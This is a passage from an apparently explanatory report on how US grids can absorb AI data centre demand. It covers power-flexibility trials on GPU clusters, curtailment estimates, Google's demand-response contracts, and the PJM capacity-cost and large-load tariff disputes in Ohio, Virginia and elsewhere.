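A later experiment in London was more demanding but hardly larger. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day test on 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a 130 kW cluster, which draws about as much power as one Blackwell rack in today's AI data centres. The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning. One was modelled on the surge in demand when football viewers switch on their kettles at half-time, and another on a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019.

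In the lightning test, the cluster reduced its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute, or held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly all their speed because the software slowed or delayed the rest.

A very large site could not simply copy the fastest response. If a 1 GW data centre cut 30% in 40 seconds, its load would fall by 450 MW a minute, more than 20 times SPP's normal limit. Norris and colleagues warn that such rapid drops could disturb voltage where the grid is weak. Grid operators may therefore want large sites to respond more slowly than their chips can.

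Williams and colleagues also tested moving inference between two Oracle clusters, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with 80 GPUs and a capacity of 60 kW. They capped the Ashburn cluster's power for three hours, and about a tenth of its requests moved to Chicago. The average wait in Ashburn for the first piece of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice. However, the requests came from a benchmarking tool rather than real users, and Chicago's load rose by only 3.1 kW. PJM runs the grid in both places, so a shift like this could relieve overloaded lines in Virginia but not a shortage of power plants across PJM.

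These trials show that chips' power use can be adjusted on a utility's instructions, which was in doubt a few years ago. It is still unclear how well the method works at a site thousands of times larger, where cooling, power supplies and many customers' jobs have to adjust together.

### How much new load could the US grid take?

Norris and colleagues asked how much new demand the US power system could serve if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed past peaks. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in their areas. Together, these 22 cover 95% of US peak demand. For each area, they assumed the system could supply no more than the highest summer and winter demand in those years.

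They then added a constant new load, *L*, to demand in every hour. If existing demand is *D* and the seasonal peak is *P*, the new customers must cut *D* + *L* − *P* whenever that number is positive. Adding up the cuts over a year and dividing by 8,760 × *L* gives the curtailment rate, the share of its maximum consumption that the new load has to give up. The researchers averaged this rate over the nine years and searched for the value of *L* that produced the rate they wanted.

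In a system with a 100 GW peak and 10 GW of new load, for example, nobody has to cut demand while existing demand is 90 GW or less. At 94 GW, the new customers must cut 4 GW. If existing demand reaches 100 GW again, they must stop using grid power entirely.

A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year would use 8,760 GWh. At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, it would give up 21.9 GWh, the equivalent of switching off completely for about 22 hours. Norris and colleagues found that the cuts would be spread over an average of 85 hours a year, so a typical cut would be about a quarter of the data centre's load.

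| Curtailment rate | New load in the US | Equivalent full shutdown per year | Hours with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than 25% | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours | 85 | 35 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours | 177 | 71 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours | 366 | 142 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 hours | 1,848 | 721 | 4.5 hours |

The 76 GW equals about 10% of the country's peak demand. The cuts are comparable to those in existing programmes. The Californian utility PG&E, for instance, runs one that may interrupt its customers for up to 180 hours a year.

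The table also shows why software like Emerald's would not be enough by itself. A data centre that could cut only 25% would fall short in 35 of the 85 hours at the lowest rate. Colangelo and colleagues cite the Duke work as evidence that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. The 200 hours are 2.3% of a year, not "far less than 1% of the time" as they write, and the 25% is an average, so some hours would need deeper cuts. Most data centres would need batteries or generators for the worst hours.

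The calculation's most serious limitation is that it leaves out transmission. It assumes that power can flow freely within each area, but a data centre may depend on a transmission line that is already full. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of the load that can be added. They also leave out how quickly power plants can change their output. They assume as much capacity in spring and autumn as at the summer or winter peak, although many plants are closed for maintenance in those seasons.

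Some of the study's assumptions lower its estimate. The calculation ignores the reserves that utilities keep above past peaks, and it assumes that data centres run at full load every hour, which real ones do not. Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare* noted that each market needs a more tailored analysis. Until regional studies include power lines, the national total is best treated as an upper estimate for sites in good locations.

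At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, PJM could take about 18 GW, or roughly three years of growth at the 5 to 7 GW that data centres are adding there annually. ERCOT could take 10 GW, about 5% of what developers submitted for Batch Zero. Ordinary growth in demand since 2024 has probably used some of this room already. Flexibility could help the most advanced projects start sooner, but most of the Texas queue would still need new lines and power plants.

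The IEA found in 2025 that existing power systems had room for all the data centre capacity it projected through 2035 if that demand were flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, or about 9 to 88 hours.

### What Google has promised

In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026) announced in March that Google had signed long-term contracts with US utilities for a total of 1 GW of demand response. The first were with Indiana Michigan Power and TVA in 2025, followed by Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Google limits or postpones some machine-learning work at the data centres covered to lower their demand during certain hours or seasons.

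Kearney reported that utilities have long made such agreements with factories and cryptocurrency miners. Google's contracts are newer in letting utilities count on the cuts when deciding how soon to connect the company's next data centres. Terrell says the contracts can bridge the gap until new power plants and storage are ready. He also concedes that each data centre can adjust its demand only so much and that the service will be available only at certain locations.

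Google runs its own software in its own buildings, so it can decide which work to delay. Google did not say in the announcement how the 1 GW is divided among the utilities, how many hours a year they can call on it or what the company pays if it fails to respond. Some of the capacity belongs to new data centres, so utilities may not be able to use all of it yet.

In late 2026, this 1 GW was still the clearest public figure for flexible data centre capacity under contract. It equals about 2% of the average power that data centres drew worldwide in 2025. The real total is higher, because it also includes customers with non-firm connections and other operators that take part in demand response through firms such as Enel X, which has enrolled data centres in North America, Ireland, Australia and Asia. But even several times 1 GW would be small next to the 76 GW in the Duke estimate. All of that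 76 GW would have to be flexible, because an area's new customers would have to take their entire load off the grid in the worst hour.

### Why operators hesitate

The IEA wants grid operators to reward flexibility with faster connections, but data centre operators worry about the cost of leaving chips idle. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI site costs USD 40,000 to 50,000 per kilowatt. Written off over five years, that is USD 8,000 to 10,000 a year for each kilowatt, or roughly USD 910 to 1,140 for every megawatt-hour the site could use. This is at least 15 times the USD 60 per megawatt-hour that some large US customers pay for electricity, so saving power is a poor reason to stop computing.

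Payments for demand response do little to change this. If a 1 GW site cut a quarter of its load for 88 hours a year, the idle equipment would cost USD 20 to 25 million. At PJM's 2025/26 capacity price, 250 MW of demand response would earn about USD 25 million. The operator would roughly break even, before any penalties for delivering its customers' work late. By contrast, Norris and colleagues mention a Bitcoin miner in Texas that earned more in one month from demand response than from mining, at times cutting its load by 95%.

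An earlier connection is worth far more. A 1 GW site that opens one month sooner earns an extra USD 0.8 to 1 billion in revenue, by Cleanview's estimate, which is more than 30 times the yearly cost of the demand cuts. Even if only a tenth of that revenue were profit, it would cover three years of cuts. Spencer and colleagues also expect faster connections to attract operators more than payments would. This gives developers still in the queue a strong reason to become flexible, but gives data centres that already have a firm connection none.

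Some operators also lack the necessary control. A company that rents out server space often cannot see what its tenants are computing, so it doesn't know which jobs could wait, and its contracts may impose strict penalties for interruptions. Spencer and colleagues suggest that customers label their jobs by urgency, much as the Phoenix team did, and agree in advance how long each can be delayed. Cloud companies could charge less for work that can wait, which would give customers a reason to label it honestly.

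Lenders and tenants need to know how often the grid operator will ask for cuts, because an open-ended right to interrupt supply is harder to price than a limit of 85 hours a year. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that by June 2026 hyperscalers and utilities had begun to trade flexible demand for faster connections but were still looking for common operating guidelines. Texas may offer one template. In July its regulators approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm. The data centre must cut its load quickly in emergencies and can take only a limited part in demand response programmes (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

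## Tariffs that decide who pays for new grid capacity

Flexible data centres need fewer new lines and power plants, but utilities still have to build some. A utility's tariff determines how the cost is split between the data centre and other customers. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, cited research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing a sharp rise in special tariffs for very large customers since early 2025.

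### How a new customer changes everyone's bill

A utility builds lines, substations and, in some states, power plants, and recovers the cost from its customers over decades. Its regulator decides how much it may collect each year and what share each customer group, such as households, shops or factories, must pay. Households pay mostly for each kilowatt-hour they use, while large customers usually also pay for each kilowatt of their highest demand.

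Suppose a utility has fixed costs of USD 1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so it has to collect USD 50 per MWh to cover them. A 500 MW data centre with an average load of 80% would buy another 3.5 TWh a year. In the table, all customers pay the same price, and any new lines and substations cost USD 300 million a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs (USD million) | Sales (TWh) | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
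| No data centre | 1,000 | 20 | USD 50 |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | 1,000 | 23.5 | USD 43 |
| Utility builds, data centre arrives in full | 1,300 | 23.5 | USD 55 |
| Utility builds, half the load arrives | 1,300 | 21.75 | USD 60 |
| Utility builds, data centre has not opened | 1,300 | 20 | USD 65 |

If the data centre uses spare capacity, a household that consumes 10 MWh a year saves about USD 75. If the utility builds for a data centre that opens two years late, the same household pays an extra USD 150 in each year of the delay. Everyone's bill falls if the upgrades cost less than USD 175 million a year, which is what the data centre would contribute at the old price, and rises if they cost more.

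Connection charges can change this result. A shallow charge covers only the direct link to the site. A deep charge also makes the developer pay for upgrades its load requires elsewhere on the grid. If a deep charge covered the full USD 300 million, other customers would pay the lower price of USD 43 even though the utility had to build new grid capacity.

Lower costs reach customers only when the regulator resets prices. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining new cost estimates with old, lower sales figures. In the example, dividing fixed costs of USD 1.3 billion by the old sales figure of 20 TWh gives a price of USD 65 per MWh. At that price, with actual sales of 23.5 TWh, the utility would collect almost USD 230 million a year more than those costs.

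### What the IEA found about prices

Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation between 2019 and 2025 in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Korea. Spencer and colleagues compared the change in electricity demand from 2019 to 2024 with the change in retail prices after inflation across US states, EU countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore, and found only a weak relationship. US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. In the European Union, prices often rose where demand was flat or falling, perhaps because high prices had made customers use less.

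The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices. It compares the power system to an established airline route, where high and reliable passenger numbers allow lower average fares. But where supply is tight, new demand can require investment that raises prices.

The comparison is weak evidence about data centres because it covers growth in demand from all causes. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not control for fuel prices, taxes, subsidies or the energy crisis of 2022. Cheap electricity attracts large customers, so demand may have grown in some states because prices there were low. State averages can hide price increases near a cluster of data centres.

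The IEA's average price could also hide a shift in costs, because it weights household and industrial prices by consumption. If households and industry each use 50 TWh, at USD 150 and USD 80 per MWh, the average is USD 115. Another 20 TWh of industrial demand at USD 80 lowers the average to USD 109, although neither group's price has fallen.

The IEA looked at forward prices in Texas, which buyers and sellers agree in advance for electricity delivered later. In March 2026 these were fairly flat through 2030, apart from seasonal swings. Traders therefore seemed either to expect new solar, wind and battery capacity to keep pace with demand or to doubt that many of the planned data centres would open. Forward prices are a useful check on alarming forecasts, but they are less reliable for distant years because few people trade those contracts.

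### Capacity costs in the PJM region

The strongest evidence that data centres raise costs comes from PJM's region in the eastern United States. PJM normally holds an auction about three years ahead to pay power plants for being available. It uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy, and customers across the region pay for it. When the forecast rises and few new plants are ready, the price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, including the capacity that existing customers need.

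PJM's capacity price rose ninefold to USD 269.92 per megawatt-day for 2025/26, and was USD 329.17, USD 333.44 and USD 325 in the next three auctions, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Temporary caps prevented further increases. Even at the capped price, the July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement for 2028/29 (PJM, 2026). The IEA's comparison of retail prices ends in 2024, before customers began paying these higher capacity prices.

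PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to the cost of each auction by comparing the actual cost with what it would have been without their existing and forecast demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for USD 6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July auction's USD 16.4 billion cost. Over four auctions, they accounted for USD 29.4 billion, or 46% of the total cost.

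For the auction before that, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the increase at USD 6.5 billion, which was 40% of the auction's actual cost and 65.5% of what the cost would have been without the increase. In the first two of the four auctions, the data centres' share was about 54%. The caps limit how far any new demand can push up the price, so the fall in that share since then does not mean that data centres matter less.

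These estimates probably overstate the long-term effect. Without data centres, low prices would have led some owners to close old plants, which would have raised the price somewhat. Spencer and colleagues also point to long waits for new plants to connect and to a rule change that reduced the capacity PJM credits to some gas plants. Data centres themselves pay part of the USD 29.4 billion.

Capacity made up only about 16% of the cost of wholesale power in PJM in 2025, Utility Dive reported. The total cost rose from USD 43.5 billion in 2024 to USD 67 billion in 2025. Based on the growth rates Utility Dive gives, capacity added almost USD 8 billion to the annual cost, and electricity itself added more than USD 13 billion. Data centres also contributed to the increase in electricity costs, though fuel prices and weather affect it too.

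Customers are also committed to paying for data centres that may never open. Utility Dive reported that about USD 6.2 billion of the USD 6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built. PJM then planned a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the 6,831 MW gap from July. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so far that the purchase could shrink to 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Much of the shortage that kept the July price at its cap may therefore have resulted from forecasts that were too high.

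### AEP Ohio's data centre tariff

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, has tried to make data centre developers commit before it builds for them. Its customers' combined demand has peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, and developers were proposing another 30,000 MW. The utility stopped signing new data centre agreements in central Ohio and asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special tariff.

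The commission approved one on 9 July 2025, adopting a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). The table compares its main terms with those of Dominion Energy's new rate class for large customers in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New or expanded data centres above 25 MW | Customers above 25 MW with a load factor above 75% |
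| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | A minimum demand charge |
| Contract | Up to 4 years of growth, then at least 8 more | 14 years, as Dominion proposed |
| Leaving early | Three years of minimum charges | An exit fee |
| Start | 2025 | January 2027 |

The minimum payment discourages developers from reserving more capacity than they need. With an 85% minimum, a data centre that contracts for 500 MW and uses 300 MW must pay for 425 MW. Under AEP Ohio's earlier tariff, which had a 65% minimum, it would have paid for 325 MW, according to the law firm Vorys. Suppose the data centre in the first example would cover the USD 300 million for new equipment if it paid for its full contracted capacity. If it never used any power, other customers would cover USD 45 million a year with an 85% minimum, compared with USD 105 million with a 65% minimum.

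AEP Ohio raises the minimum gradually as a site fills with servers, and gives smaller data centres easier terms. Developers must post collateral unless they have both a strong credit rating and ample cash. They can pay the exit fee and leave only after an initial period, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement and proposed an alternative. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the alternative would have moved more costs onto household bills. The counsel has a stake in the dispute, since it represents households and signed the settlement. But the companies also had a lot to lose from a high minimum charge, because data centres fill slowly and often use much less capacity than they reserve.

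Manufacturers objected for a different reason, arguing that a utility should not single out one industry. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has taken the case to the state's Supreme Court. According to EPRI, the commission held that data centres carry "industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. If demand for AI fell, many data centres could cut their consumption at once, while a utility's factories are less likely to decline together. Dominion's rate class partly avoids the manufacturers' objection because it selects customers by size and steady demand rather than industry.

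Developers originally wanted 30,000 MW of capacity from AEP Ohio. Once the utility asked them to pay, projects totalling about 13,000 MW paid for an engineering study, and those totalling only 5,642 MW then signed contracts, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). AEP said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, which is also the purpose of deposits in the Texas queue.

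The manufacturers reply that AEP never used the 30,000 MW for planning and has not changed what it tells PJM about future demand. If so, the tariff has not reduced the capacity that customers pay for through PJM's auctions. Nor can anyone tell how many of the missing projects were speculative and how many moved to states with easier terms. The signed contracts are better evidence than the size of the drop, because developers accepted 12-year obligations for more than half of AEP Ohio's usual peak.

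The tariff's stricter terms apply only to new and expanded projects. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, more than two-thirds of the almost 18,000 MW reported as under contract in February 2026.

In October AEP said that large customers across all its states had contracted for 84 GW, an increase of 22% (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Most of the increase came from a single 10.4 GW data centre that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. The project includes about 10.2 GW of gas plants and high-voltage lines that AEP Ohio would build (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). A strict tariff evidently does not deter a determined developer. But this one customer could need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers together used at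 their highest recent peak, so its finances would matter to everyone else on the system.

The commission has since added other protections. WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reported that the commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centres in April 2026, but that the consumer advocate still expected rates to rise for AEP Ohio's customers.

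In August the commission set rules for how data centres buy the electricity itself. Ohio customers can choose among competing suppliers, and those who do not choose one get a default service, for which AEP Ohio buys power at auction. If a large data centre suddenly switched to that service, the extra demand could raise its price for households. A data centre must now give 180 days' notice before switching and pay the full cost of the power AEP Ohio buys for it, according to the commission's announcement in the Athens County Independent.

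### Laws, orders and promises

Spencer and colleagues report that, like AEP Ohio and Dominion, utilities or regulators in 24 US states have proposed or approved some combination of collateral, minimum payments, schedules for increasing demand and exit fees. Few states have made data centres pay all the costs they cause. Georgia's legislature considered a ban on passing the cost of serving data centres to other customers but chose more flexible protections. Outside the United States, large customers mostly pay ordinary tariffs, though Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what other large customers pay.

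On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. Their Ratepayer Protection Pledge includes paying for grid upgrades and obtaining additional generation. The pledge is voluntary, and customers cannot enforce it. Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the promise under PJM's current rules because they buy capacity in the same auction as everyone else.

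A company can make such a promise binding by asking a regulator to write it into a tariff. Microsoft did this in Nevada, where Google already had its Clean Transition Tariff. Under Microsoft's proposal, large customers would pay for infrastructure built specifically for their projects, on top of standard charges for the wider grid (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). Once regulators approve a tariff like this, the company has to pay even if its priorities change.

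| Measure in 2026 | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Grid upgrades and new generation | None |
| Microsoft's Nevada proposal | Infrastructure for specific projects | Binding if regulators approve it |
| Florida's Senate Bill 484 | Prices and policies for large customers | Binds the state regulator |
| Ohio's August order | Default power supply | Binds AEP Ohio and its data centre customers |
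| PJM's backstop purchase | New capacity for 2028/29 | Depends on FERC's approval of the revised terms |

Florida's law took effect on 1 July and directs the state's regulator to set and enforce rate structures for very large customers (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff*). The first disputes show how much depends on the regulator. Duke Energy Florida said its proposed terms complied with the law. The state's public counsel, who represents customers, said the terms did not meet even the law's most basic provisions and that the utility had not tried to meet them (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*).

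PJM's backstop purchase would put some of the regional cost on the areas where large loads are growing. Under the revised plan (PJM, 2026), PJM would start buying in March 2027, under contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than USD 555 per megawatt-day. At that price, 6,831 MW would cost about USD 1.4 billion a year, while 630 MW would cost less than USD 130 million. PJM would charge the companies that supply electricity in each area according to the growth in large loads there. State tariffs would then have to pass the cost on to the right customers. Ohio's utilities commission (PUCO) wants data centres to pay all of it.

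Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order on large loads did not settle who pays for upgrades to the wider transmission network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

Companies have also given money directly, but the sums are small. Five data centre companies contributed USD 8.4 million to help AEP Ohio customers with their bills, enough to help about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). The average of about USD 400 each is a real help to those who receive it, but the utility's other customers get nothing.

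### The costs a tariff cannot reach

A tariff works best for equipment that a utility builds for one identifiable customer. It can make a developer pay for a substation even if the data centre opens late or half empty, and it gives speculators a reason to withdraw before construction starts. If the charges are high enough, the data centre may even lower other customers' bills.

The protection weakens over time. If a line lasts 40 years and the utility recovers its cost in equal yearly amounts, 70% is still unpaid when a 12-year contract ends. The dispute over Google's contract in Minnesota centres on the same problem. A data centre that leaves with five years left on its contract pays three years of minimum charges, or 60% of what it would have owed. Other customers may lose nothing if a new data centre takes over the capacity, but that is least likely after a slump in AI, when many operators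 would leave at once. If an operator goes bankrupt, the utility may recover little beyond the collateral.

A local tariff also cannot undo an increase in the regional price. Suppose new data centres raise PJM's capacity price from USD 200 to USD 325 per megawatt-day. A factory that needs 100 MW of capacity then pays USD 4.6 million more a year, even if the data centres pay in full for every megawatt they use. Data centres in Ohio can also raise household bills in New Jersey, whatever terms Ohio's regulators set.

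To separate the two groups, Bowring wants large new data centres to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would stop paying for forecasts that prove too high. But they would still pay for the effect of data centres already on the grid, as the monitor noted in an earlier analysis cited by the American Public Power Association. New data centres would have to find power plants that can be built in time, and the wait for gas turbines makes that difficult.
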